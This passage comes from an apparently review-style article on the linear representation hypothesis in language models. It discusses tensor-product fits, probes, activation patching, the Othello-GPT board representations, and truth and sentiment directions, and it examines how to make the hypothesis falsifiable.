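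For language, they generated 29,645 sentences like "the linguist will see the student" from 77 occupations and five verbs. The subject, verb and object were the roles, and the three content words were the fillers. In language models, they fitted the final-layer activation at the full stop, when the model has processed the whole sentence. They also fitted three embedding models.

The table gives R² on held-out sentences. The last two columns are for sparse autoencoders with one feature per filler-role pair. Zhang and McCoy trained one kind with labels for the pairs and calculated the other from the fitted tensor product.

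| Model | Tensor product | Trained autoencoder | Calculated autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.940 | 0.968 | 0.929 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.916 | 0.987 | 0.968 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.900 | 0.965 | 0.916 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.705 | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.644 | 0.989 | 0.982 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.742 | 0.991 | 0.985 |

The fits are good for the embedding models, with R² of at least 0.90, but they leave between a quarter and just over a third of the variance unexplained in the language models. The autoencoders score higher because their input is the activation they reconstruct. Their 159 feature values can carry details that the three words don't determine, so an R² of 0.993 for Qwen3-8B doesn't mean that the tensor product explains 99% of the variance.

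### Analogies, probes and patches from one fit

The same fit replaces several other methods. To change the subject from "doctor" to "lawyer", one can calculate the offset

W vec((lawyer − doctor) ⊗ r_subject)

instead of subtracting two activations. This matched or beat ordinary vector arithmetic on analogies between whole sentences, even though Zhang and McCoy allowed the sentences in the question as answers, as Linzen had done for words.

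A probe takes three steps. It approximately reverses W, unbinds the role, and compares the result with every filler vector. If W⁺ is the approximate inverse and F has the filler vectors as its rows, the scores are

F · (W⁺(h − b))uⱼ,

where the entries of W⁺(h − b) are first put back into a matrix. Every step is linear apart from the constant, so the result is an ordinary linear probe. In Qwen3-8B, the calculated probes identified the subject, verb and object with 98% to 100% accuracy, almost the same as trained probes. In ModernBERT, the calculated probe for the subject got 90%, compared with 99% for the trained one.

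The recurrent networks were harder to probe. In the GRU that reversed sequences, a trained probe recovered the first number only 59% of the time and a calculated one 57%, although the decoder was almost perfect when given the fitted tensor product. An activation can therefore fit the formula closely without every pair being easy to read linearly, because W may squeeze the products together. Better probes might exist, though, since the calculated probe beat the trained one by 10 points for one position in another network.

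Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In these tests, one prompt began "the linguist will see the student" and the other "the actor will see the student". Both continued with "the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with the first sentence's subject. Zhang and McCoy calculated the replacement activation from the difference between the two subject bindings instead of running the model on the other prompt. In all three language models, the effects of calculated and real patches correlated above 0.999 across layers and token positions.

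### Each pair as an ordinary feature

All these results are also compatible with the ordinary additive account. If "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object" are two separate features, each with its own vector, adding vectors is enough to explain the offsets, autoencoder features and patches, without any multiplication.

The tensor product formula can reduce to this account. If every filler and every role has its own axis, each product f ⊗ r has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so W contributes a separate column for each pair, and those columns can be any vectors. The fits to sentences had enough dimensions for this, with at least 128 for 82 words and four for three roles. Zhang and McCoy take the success of their probes as a sign that the subject and object roles share filler vectors, but the same calculation would work if the vectors for every pair were unrelated.

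McCoy and colleagues reply in their 2026 paper that separate features would require an implausibly large vocabulary. For example, 50,000 words and 20 roles would make a million pairs. This objection is weak, because a model can store a great many features in superposition when few are present at once.

Experiments on a board game illustrate how little a good fit proves. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied a transformer trained on moves in Othello. Ordinary linear probes need 192 directions to read the board, one for each of 64 squares and three states (empty, the current player's piece or the opponent's). A tensor product probe instead maps the activation to a matrix B and scores state c on square s by

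rₛᵀBf_c.

So every square shares the same three state vectors. With 52 dimensions for squares and two for states, this probe matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy using 58% of their parameters. Compressing the linear probes to the same number of parameters reduced their accuracy to 85%. A trilinear version, which gives each row and each column of the board its own vector and multiplies three vectors instead of two, also had nearly perfect accuracy.

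The tensor product probe's parameters also yield 192 directions close to those of the separately trained linear probes. Lee and colleagues suggest that linear directions may be projections of a richer structure, but don't claim that the network itself uses tensor products.

As a control, they replaced the network's activations with sums of random vectors, one for each combination of square and state, so the vectors for different squares were unrelated. A tensor product probe trained on these sums also reached 99%. Sharing among the probe's parameters therefore doesn't imply sharing in the activations.

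The square vectors that the probes learned provide better evidence. Distances along rows and columns explained 54% of the variance in the cosines between these vectors for the real network, compared with 24% for the random code. The real activations seem to contain some of the board's layout, but this is a weaker claim than saying that squares and states combine by multiplication.

### Predicting pairs that the fit has never seen

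Shared structure can predict something that a list of unrelated pair vectors can't. Suppose sentences with a fox as subject show that its filler vector is halfway between the other two, at (½, ½). Then

fox ⊗ object = ½(cat ⊗ object) + ½(dog ⊗ object),

so we can calculate the vector for a fox as object without ever having seen one. If "fox as object" were a separate feature, its vector could point anywhere.

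This prediction works because the fox's vector depends linearly on those of the cat and dog. Without some linear dependence among the filler vectors or among the role vectors, the formula would not restrict a new filler-role pair. Exact unbinding, however, requires the role vectors to be linearly independent.

McCoy and colleagues confirmed in 2026 that such a test can separate the two accounts. They built one encoder that used a tensor product and another that gave every pair its own random vector, and trained decoders to copy sequences from both. Tensor products fitted to the encoders approximated both well on familiar pairs, but on unseen pairs they worked for the first encoder and failed completely for the second.

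Zhang and McCoy ran a smaller test of this kind. For sequences, they withheld one number at each of the six positions and tested the fits on sequences containing at least one of these number-position pairs. Decoder accuracy averaged 94% and ranged from 82% to 100% across networks. For sentences, they withheld seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects. Average R² fell only from 0.973 to 0.951, but they tested just the three embedding models and didn't check whether the approximations preserved behaviour.

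McCoy and colleagues ran the missing test on language models. They fitted tensor-product approximations to activations at the full stop in lists and two-clause sentences, using seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. A separately trained decoder then tried to reconstruct the exact text from each approximation. If n word-role pairs are new and the fit has learned nothing about how words and roles combine, the best strategy is to put the n leftover words in random order. This succeeds with probability 1/n!, or one time in six for three new pairs. In the middle layers, reconstruction was substantially more accurate than that for all seven models.

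The success depended on a penalty that pushes whole dimensions of the filler and role vectors to zero. In a preliminary test on three of the models with five new pairs, accuracy was 0% without the penalty and 86% to 90% with it. We would expect this from the argument about dependent fillers, because with too many dimensions the fit can store each familiar pair separately and learn nothing that applies to new ones.

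That decoder wasn't part of the language model, so they also replaced GPT-OSS's activations with the approximations across the task input, at every layer, in six tasks on arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. Accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. With new pairs, the approximations beat the random-order baseline in every task except arithmetic.

They could also edit a role. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the product for "polite" as the object's adjective and added the product for "polite" as the subject's adjective, and the model behaved as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit to fillers and roles, the average success rate was 90%. These results show that the model uses the information in the pairs, but a list of separate pair vectors would allow the same edits. The evidence for shared structure comes from the unseen pairs.

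### Roles chosen by hand

Researchers specified the roles in advance in all these experiments. A fit can succeed even when those roles are more detailed than the ones the network uses. For example, roles that combine positions counted from both ends can perfectly describe a network that tracks only positions counted from the start. An earlier method learned roles automatically, but neither of the 2026 studies that fitted whole activations used it.

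Fixed templates make the roles harder to identify. In sentences built like "the linguist will see the student", the subject is always the second word, so a fit can't separate grammatical role from position. When McCoy and colleagues varied the syntax, roles based on word order described the activations at the full stop much better than syntactic roles did. In GPT-OSS's grammar tasks, however, edits consistent with sentence structure worked, while those consistent only with word order mostly failed.

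In language models, the tests with unseen pairs generally needed fixed templates. Without them, a noun withheld as "subject" might still have appeared as "second word" during fitting, so the pair wouldn't have been new to a network that tracks word order. It is therefore unknown how well the fillers and roles would predict new combinations in ordinary text, where sentence structure varies and nobody has listed the roles beforehand.

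## Which sense the published experiments tested

McCoy and colleagues checked both what an activation contained and how the model behaved when they replaced it. Many better-known experiments checked only one. Lee and colleagues call the first question formation (whether a feature becomes linearly readable) and the second use (whether later layers rely on it).

The subspace, decodability and additive senses are claims about the representations a model forms, while the intervention sense is a claim about whether the model uses them. In Lee and colleagues' definition, a model uses a linearly readable feature if a specified edit to the activation changes the output as a real change in the feature would. An edit can also produce such a change through a dormant pathway, so a successful edit still needs the checks described earlier.

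### Place and time: decoding alone

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) trained linear probes on Llama-2 models to predict coordinates or dates from the last token of news headlines and the names of places, people and artworks. The probes improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. At 60% depth in the 70B model, R² on unseen names was 0.91 for places worldwide, 0.84 for the death years of historical figures and 0.36 for places in New York City. MLP probes raised these scores by at most 0.015.

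A probe could get such scores from a network that doesn't represent latitude. The network might have a separate direction for each country, all at right angles to one another. A probe could then give Norway's direction a weight of 65 and Kenya's a weight of 0, and predict a latitude near 65 degrees north for every Norwegian town. The latitudes would come from the probe's training labels.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether their probes relied on separate country directions by leaving whole countries out of the training data. A probe built from such directions would have learned nothing about a missing country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so guessing gives 0.5. In the 70B model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for missing countries. For historical figures, leaving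 out a century hardly changed the error. The probes placed missing countries in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance. These results count against separate country directions, though features for larger regions could still explain them.

Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that decoding a feature from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it, so they looked for neurons whose weights resembled the probe vectors. Fixing one "time neuron" in Llama-2 7B at different values changed the decade that the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. A neuron adds its value times a fixed output vector to the residual stream, so fixing its value is a form of steering, but they steered with that vector and not with the probe vectors.

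A date can be readable from a model's activations without lying on a straight line. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fitted a curve to how layer 16 of Llama-2 7B represents the release dates of works from the same dataset.

### Truth: decoding and intervention

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested the same vectors for both decoding and intervention. To find where LLaMA-2-13B stores the truth of a statement, they took "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from the same sentence about Toronto. The activations that affected whether the model labeled the statement true or false included those at the city's name and, up to layer 15, those at the end of the statement.

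They then trained two probes on statements about cities, one by logistic regression and the other by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The two were about equally accurate on a new kind of statement, such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'".

The intervention added each vector to false translations and subtracted it from true ones. Each vector was scaled so that, according to its own probe, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model judged the edited statements as confidently as real statements of the opposite kind.

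| Training data and probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, difference of averages | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
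| Likely and unlikely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, one of the two city vectors had several times the effect of the other, although a decoding test would have given both about the same score. A likely reason is that some of the logistic regression's weights only cancelled other features, as in the cat probe. In the 70B model, the difference mostly disappeared.

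The bottom row makes the successful interventions harder to interpret. Its vector came from text that contained no factual statements and ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely one. Probes trained on this text did worse than chance at detecting truth on some datasets, yet the vector steered the 13B model well. For Spanish translations, the truth of a statement and its probability under the 70B model have a correlation of 0.95, so the intervention doesn't show which of the two the model responds to. The correlation is −0.89 for negated translations, so repeating the intervention on those would separate the effect of truth from that of likelihood.

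The 13B model also lacked the single truth direction that the subspace sense requires. The step from false to true for "x is larger than y" pointed the opposite way from the step for "x is smaller than y". In the 70B model, the two shared a direction.

### Sentiment and the Golden Gate Bridge

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) used five methods to find a sentiment direction from a few dozen adjectives. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the cosine similarities between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99.

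The directions differed more in their effects. In Pythia-1.4B, swapping activations along the direction found by distributed alignment search reversed 53.5% of the model's sentiment classifications of phrases from real film reviews. Swapping along the other four directions reversed 12% to 17%, and swapping along a random one reversed 0.6%. Removing the sentiment direction also eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy on such reviews, which is unusually direct evidence that the model uses that direction.

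A follow-up, *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), tests something closer to the subspace sense. It compares positive and negative descriptions of the same event to see whether the difference between their activations varies with how the language is used.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, rather than choosing features in advance. They found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic, it was active for mentions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers strengthened the feature, Claude's answers began to focus on the bridge.

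*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to naming features after the examples that activate them most. Most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Strengthening a feature can therefore have a striking effect even if weak activation is poor evidence that the concept is present.

### Linear relational maps

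Some researchers use "linear" for a relation between two activations. To complete "Miles Davis plays the", a model has to get from the musician to "trumpet". Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one affine map could do this for every musician:

o ≈ Ws + b.

Here s is the subject's activation, usually at a middle layer, and o is the final activation, from which the model predicts the object. They calculated W from the model's derivatives, which measure how much each number in o changes when a number in s changes slightly. They averaged these over eight examples and rescaled the result.

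*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) notes that this calculation assumes only that the model's function is differentiable, so it gives a linear approximation even when the function is nonlinear. For example, the linear approximation to s² at s = 1 is 2s − 1, which gives 5 instead of 9 at s = 3. The relation is linear only if the map also works for new subjects.

These maps fit none of the four senses neatly. If W were the identity matrix, every subject would have the same offset from its object, much as in the subspace sense. But Hernandez and colleagues found that a fixed offset reproduced the model's answers less well than the full map. The map does imply a probe for each object y, because

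⟨γ(y), Ws + b⟩ = ⟨Wᵀγ(y), s⟩ + ⟨γ(y), b⟩,

so Wᵀγ(y) reads y's score from the subject, leaving aside the final normalisation. The map also predicts how to edit the subject. To change the object from o to o′, researchers add W⁺(o′ − o) to s, where W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W. This vector depends on both objects, so "plays the instrument" has no steering vector of its own.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations in GPT-J, using only facts that the model recalled correctly. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. It worked poorly for companies and their CEOs, so a model can know a set of facts without decoding them linearly. (Scores from different papers need care. Hernandez and colleagues define "faithfulness" as agreement with the model's own prediction, while *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*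 (2025) defines it as accuracy in predicting the object.)

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) report in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* that the training data partly determines which relations are linear. They counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared together in training, across 25 relations and eight stages in the training of two OLMo models. A relation's average count correlated with the success rate of edits at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of subjects alone and 0.59 for objects alone.

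On average, edits worked more than 90% of the time once this count passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it didn't matter how early in training the count passed the threshold. Some rarer relations also had good linear maps. Frequency may not be the direct cause, because linearity also rose with the model's accuracy at recalling the facts, and Merullo and colleagues didn't alter the training data.

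*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) uses relational maps to find vectors for categories. For example, it derives a vector for being part of Japan from facts like "Osaka is part of Japan". The decoding test is whether a place's activation has its largest inner product with the right vector. The intervention test is whether subtracting one category's vector and adding another's makes the new category more probable than the old one.

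In Llama 3.1 8B, decoding accuracy ranged from 0.52 to 0.93 across five domains, such as places and organisms, and intervention success ranged from 0.35 to 0.67. When the researchers applied one domain's map to another domain, decoding remained fairly accurate but interventions often failed. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, decoding accuracy was 0.76 and intervention success was only 0.12.

When the study used simple sentences instead of multiple-choice questions, intervention success in Qwen3 14B rose from 0.12–0.58 to 0.38–0.78. A failed intervention may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the representation. This weakens the explanation the study suggests, that the representations behind Qwen's predictions may not be linear.

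### Nine results compared

Researchers still cite the results from 2023 and 2024 as evidence for the hypothesis, though newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

| Study | Year | Main result | Layer | Sense tested | Left untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and Tegmark | 2023 | Probes predict places' coordinates with an R² of 0.91 | All; best from about halfway | Decodability | Whether the model uses the probe's direction |
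| Marks and Tegmark | 2023 | A truth vector has 77% of the full effect on false statements | Up to layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B | Decodability, intervention | Truth apart from likelihood; side effects |
| Tigges and colleagues | 2023 | Swaps reverse 53.5% of verdicts on reviews | Best near the middle | Decodability, intervention | Side effects on other concepts |
| Hernandez and colleagues | 2023 | Affine maps work for 48% of relations | Usually middle to last | None neatly | How the model decodes the other relations |
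| Templeton and colleagues | 2024 | Strengthening a feature makes answers focus on the bridge | Middle | Decodability, intervention | Whether activations are exact sums of features |
| Park and colleagues | 2024 | Word pairs beat random pairs for 26 of 27 concepts | Output layer | Subspace, decodability, intervention | Middle layers |
| Guo and colleagues | 2025 | Sums put the true average in the nearest five 52–59% of the time | Mostly final sentence embeddings | Additive | Interactions between features; use |
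| Merullo and colleagues | 2025 | Edit success correlates at 0.82 with co-occurrence | Middle to last | None neatly | Whether frequency causes linearity |
| *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* | 2026 | Accuracy of 0.52–0.93, intervention success of 0.35–0.67 | Layers 12 to 21 for the maps in Llama 3.1 8B | Decodability, intervention | Side effects on other concepts |

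The place and time probes are evidence of formation only, as are Guo and colleagues' sums. The other seven studies include some test of use, but most measured only whether the target changed. One exception is Park and colleagues, who checked selectivity at the output layer. None of the nine studies tested all four senses on the same feature.

### Papers that assume the hypothesis

Lee and colleagues sort papers that mention the hypothesis into eight groups. The 38 papers in the largest group assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method. Eleven papers give supporting examples and six give counterexamples. Only Merullo and colleagues' paper examines when linear representations arise. The survey leaves out most work that doesn't use the phrase, including much of the earlier research on probes.

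Templeton and colleagues' paper belongs to both the group that assumes the hypothesis and the group that supports it. The paper finds interpretable vectors using a sparse autoencoder, which already assumes additivity, so the result is weaker support than it looks.

If the hypothesis fails for a particular feature and layer, measurements made there with a linear method are still valid, but a nonlinear method might have found more. Lee and colleagues mainly object to papers using evidence from other features and layers as support. For instance, finding gender vectors at the output layer gives little reason to expect that a network represents deception linearly in its middle layers.

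### Theory at the last layer, evidence in the middle

Jiang and co-authors argued in 2024 that next-word training encourages linear structure. Their analysis, like Park and colleagues' proofs, covers only the final activation. But Lee and colleagues observe that linear representations in experiments are usually clearest in middle layers. They cite a study of six behaviours, including hallucination and refusal, in which probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28.

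Features may be harder to find in the final layer partly because its activation is only used to predict the next word, so it can drop information about the text that doesn't help with that. Steering there also leaves no later layers to process the change. Neither reason explains why features are linear in the middle layers, which Lee and colleagues list as an open problem.

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) propose an architectural explanation. Attention blocks read the residual stream through linear maps at every layer, so a feature that passes through such a map must occupy a fixed subspace. But their theorem covers only features that a linear function can already recover, so it doesn't explain why a feature becomes linearly readable.

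In an experiment that bears more directly on that question, they trained a two-layer transformer on modular division with an MLP in place of its linear output layer. The network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some other runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. Training can therefore produce either a linear or a nonlinear code when the output layer doesn't require a linear one, at least in a small network doing arithmetic.

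## Whether the hypothesis can be falsified

If training can produce either a linear or a non-linear code, some experiments should count against the hypothesis. Which experiments count depends on how many features the hypothesis covers. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguishes a strong version, in which directions represent "all (or the vast majority of)" the features a network uses, from a weak version, in which they represent "some or many" of them.

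### "All" and "some"

If the claim covers all features, one counterexample refutes it, and the usual candidates are the circular representations of weekdays and the onion representations in small recurrent networks. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a strict form of the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. If the claim covers only the vast majority of features, a counterexample settles little, because nobody can yet count the features a network uses. Lee and colleagues omit the "vast majority" qualifier when they restate Smith's definition, so their strong version is easier to refute than his.

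Even the claim that all features are linearly represented can't be refuted without agreement on what the features are. Someone could describe the weekday circle as two features, the cosine and the sine of an angle, and give each a direction. Smith adds that a network may follow a rule without representing it anywhere. A chess model could move its knights correctly through a collection of heuristics, with no component that encodes how knights move. If the rule isn't a feature of that network, the lack of a direction for it doesn't refute the claim.

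The weak version, by contrast, can't be falsified. One convincing example makes it true, and its defenders can answer any number of failures by saying that those features weren't among the "some" it covers. Smith considers the weak version well supported, while Lee and colleagues doubt that it deserves to be called a hypothesis. These views are compatible, because the weak version is true but predicts nothing about the next feature or the next model.

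### Black and white, mine and yours

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black or white pieces on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opposing pieces it traps in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random games. The training data included no description of the board or the rules, but only 0.01% of the model's top predictions were illegal moves.

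Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from an activation whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe got 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong. They concluded that if the network represented the board, it didn't do so in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network with different labels. Because the network predicts moves for both players in turn, they labelled each piece as the current player's or the opponent's. The table gives their probes' percentage accuracy at each layer, numbered from 0.

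| Layer | Black, white or empty (linear probe) | Black, white or empty (non-linear probe) | Mine, yours or empty (linear probe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

(Lee and colleagues describe this as a seven-layer model, but both Othello papers give eight layers.)

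A small example shows why colour is hard to read. Let m be 1 if the piece on a square belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let p be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The piece is black when m·p = 1. If the activation is (m, p), black pieces are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and white ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each colour occupies two diagonally opposite corners of a square, so no line separates black from white.

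On black's turns alone, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a linear probe should work for either. Nanda's blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* reports that probes trained only on odd moves or only on even moves were nearly perfect. They also worked reasonably well on the other half of the moves once their output was flipped.

The linear colour probe still reaches about 75% accuracy because it can identify which squares are empty. About 53% of squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that identified all of those and chose a colour at random for every other square would score 53 + 47/2, or about 76%.

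### Discovery or rescue

A sceptic could object that researchers saw the linear probe fail and then searched for labels on which it would succeed. Such labels always exist, because for any vector b, a linear probe can perfectly decode the value of ⟨b, h⟩, whatever the network does.

Nanda and colleagues accept that the choice of feature is partly a matter of perspective. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation equals the squared distance between two objects. One could say that the neuron represents distance non-linearly or that it represents squared distance linearly. The second description may be more natural for that network, since the law of gravity uses the square.

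There are good reasons to call "mine or yours" a discovery. A single change of labels made the linear probe work on all 64 squares and explained why the linear colour probe had failed. The new labels also fit the game, because swapping the colour of every piece turns black's legal moves into white's. They led to further findings about the network, such as attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) later found that a linear probe for the new labels succeeded even on a network with one layer.

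According to the blog post, Chris Olah had predicted in advance that the non-linear probe was computing colour from an underlying linear representation. This prediction could have failed, and Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both Othello papers, had expected the representation to be non-linear.

The steering results do little to decide between the two descriptions of the board, because both give about the same control. Nanda and colleagues flipped a piece by adding a probe's vector to the activation at every layer, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10. Li and colleagues had already reduced it to 0.12 with edits that used gradient descent on the non-linear colour probe. The flipped probes are better evidence for the new description, because they show that a direction learned on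 one player's turns keeps its meaning on the other's.

Even though the probe works with the new labels, it is still false that this network linearly represents which pieces are black across all moves. Redefining a feature becomes an ad hoc rescue of the hypothesis when researchers use the new success to dismiss the old failure, or when their only reason to prefer the new feature is that the probe works.

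### A claim with every variable fixed

To close the escape route, Lee and colleagues want every claim to fix all the variables in the definition they proposed in September 2026. In symbols, for a feature y, a distribution of inputs D, a loss function ℓ and a tolerance ε, a model has formed a linear representation at a given layer if some matrix W and constant b satisfy

average over D of ℓ(W·h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε.

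A claim that a feature is linearly represented must state whether it means that a linear probe can decode the feature from the model's activations or that the model uses the representation. Researchers can test whether the model uses it only by editing the activations.

Under this definition, the Othello results no longer conflict. If we test layer 4 on all moves, with the share of wrong answers as the loss and a tolerance of 0.05, "mine, yours or empty" passes with an error of 0.01 and "black, white or empty" fails with an error of 0.25. On odd moves alone, "black, white or empty" should pass too. Because the claim is explicitly about colour, nobody can dismiss a failure by saying that colour wasn't one of the "some features" the hypothesis covers.

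The definition still allows some empty claims. Suppose one text in 10,000 mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Setting W to zero and always answering "no" gives an error of 0.0001, so the feature passes at a tolerance of 0.001 in every network, trained or not. A pass is only meaningful if the tolerance is lower than the error of the best constant answer. Researchers also have to set the tolerance before they see the results. Otherwise they could choose 0.26, and the Othello colours would pass.

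The definition also allows features that are linearly represented by construction. For a fixed model, the activation h(x) is a function of the input, so y(x) = ⟨b, h(x)⟩ is a permitted feature with zero error. Lee and colleagues explicitly allow the feature strengths from sparse autoencoders as targets, and many of those are linear readings of the activation with low values set to zero. A claim of linear representation is more informative if researchers specify the feature without consulting the activations.

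The part about use also needs a restriction, because it doesn't require the edit to be linear or connected to W. Li and colleagues' gradient edits could therefore count as evidence that the network uses the representation found by Nanda and colleagues' linear probe. Sutter and colleagues proved that without some such restriction, edits can match any network to any algorithm.

### Additivity is missing

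Lee and colleagues' definition doesn't cover the additive sense, although they say it unifies the ways researchers have studied the hypothesis. The activation (z₁, z₂, z₁z₂) meets the definition for both features, but it isn't a sum of one vector per feature. The activation z₁ + 2z₂ is such a sum, but its first feature doesn't meet the definition at any small tolerance. Garg and colleagues likewise treat linear accessibility as a stronger hypothesis than linear representation.

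The definition allows the target to be a vector, so the target could be the proposed sum itself. But the claim can then pass even when the activation isn't additive, because the matrix W can discard whatever doesn't fit the sum. For example, the activation (z₁, z₂, z₁z₂) isn't additive, but if the proposed sum is (z₁, z₂, 0), a W that sets the third coordinate to zero produces it exactly.

An additive claim has to predict the whole activation from the features:

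average over D of ‖h(x) − a₀ − z₁(x)a₁ − … − zₘ(x)aₘ‖² ≤ ε.

The vectors would have to be fixed in advance, and D should contain new combinations of features. This would make a reasonable third part of the definition.

A rival proposal, made by Yao and colleagues in the same month, does include the additive sense. It requires a claim to specify the allowed changes of coordinates, the kind of mathematical object that represents the feature, the procedure that computes it and the property asserted of it. It doesn't list the test data or the tolerance separately. The two proposals complement each other, because Lee and colleagues' version can't distinguish a probe vector from a steering vector and Yao and colleagues' doesn't specify how much error is acceptable.

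### From one feature back to a general claim

For one small network, eight layers, 64 squares and two sets of labels give 1,024 separate claims. Each can be false, but each is closer to a measurement than to a hypothesis about neural networks, and none can be used to predict the others. Lee and colleagues accept this and argue that a falsifiable version of the hypothesis has to be about one specific feature.

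Local claims can still be combined into a general one that a single large study could refute. For example, the general claim could be that in language models with more than a billion parameters, at least 90% of the features on a published list pass at some layer with a tolerance of 0.05. The tests of grammaticality on 67 datasets come close to this form, since they measure the share of datasets on which probes succeed for models of different sizes.

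A better hypothesis would also predict which features are represented linearly. Merullo and colleagues took a step toward this by finding that relations tend to be linear when their subjects and objects often appear together in training data. Lee and colleagues list as an open problem the general question of why some combinations of model, layer, feature and data give linear representations and others don't.

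### Rejecting "no structure"

Some researchers test linearity as a statistical hypothesis. In a permutation test, they shuffle the labels many times, retrain the probe each time, and count how often it does as well as the probe trained on the real labels. The null hypothesis is that labels and activations are unrelated.

*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) ran 200 such shuffles for each of five text representations. The real probes scored far above the shuffled ones, so all five representations got p = 1/201, or about 0.005, the lowest value the test can give. The real probes' scores varied, but the identical p-values can't show which representation encodes the labels more linearly.

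Rejecting the null shows that a linear function captures some information about the labels, but not that it recovers them. The Othello colour probes were right on 75% to 80% of squares in most layers, compared with 53% for always answering "empty". Over thousands of positions, that difference would be highly significant. Someone relying on this test would conclude that the network linearly represents the board, although the probe does little better than chance on the colour of a piece. Li and colleagues compared their probe with an untrained network instead and drew the opposite conclusion.

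Li and colleagues also had a better baseline than the later paper. Their linear probes classified 71% to 73% of squares correctly on an untrained network, while Nanda and colleagues report only 34% to 37%. Always answering "empty" would score higher than 37%, so the later baseline is too low to show how much training contributed to the 99% accuracy.

A representation can have nonlinear structure, and a curve usually has some linear trend. As Lee and colleagues note, researchers also have to assume what activations would look like without linear structure, and what they test depends on that assumption. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* shuffles labels when it measures decoding. To test whether differences are parallel across conditions, it instead scrambles the order of the coordinates separately in each condition, which destroys any shared direction.

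Some experiments can at least show where linearity fails. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) estimates a concept's direction in one setting and tests whether it fits matched image pairs from every other setting, using random pairs as the baseline. Vision models trained on labelled images had consistent directions within a setting, but only some of these carried over to other settings, while almost all did in CLIP models. Beating random pairs is still a low standard, as it was for the word pairs in LLaMA-2.

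A stronger test would reverse the null hypothesis and try to reject the claim that a probe's error rate exceeds the tolerance. If a probe makes 5 mistakes on 1,000 new texts, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is about 1.1%. That rules out an error rate above 2% and directly supports a claim with a 2% tolerance for texts of the same kind.

### Steering vectors and dictionary features

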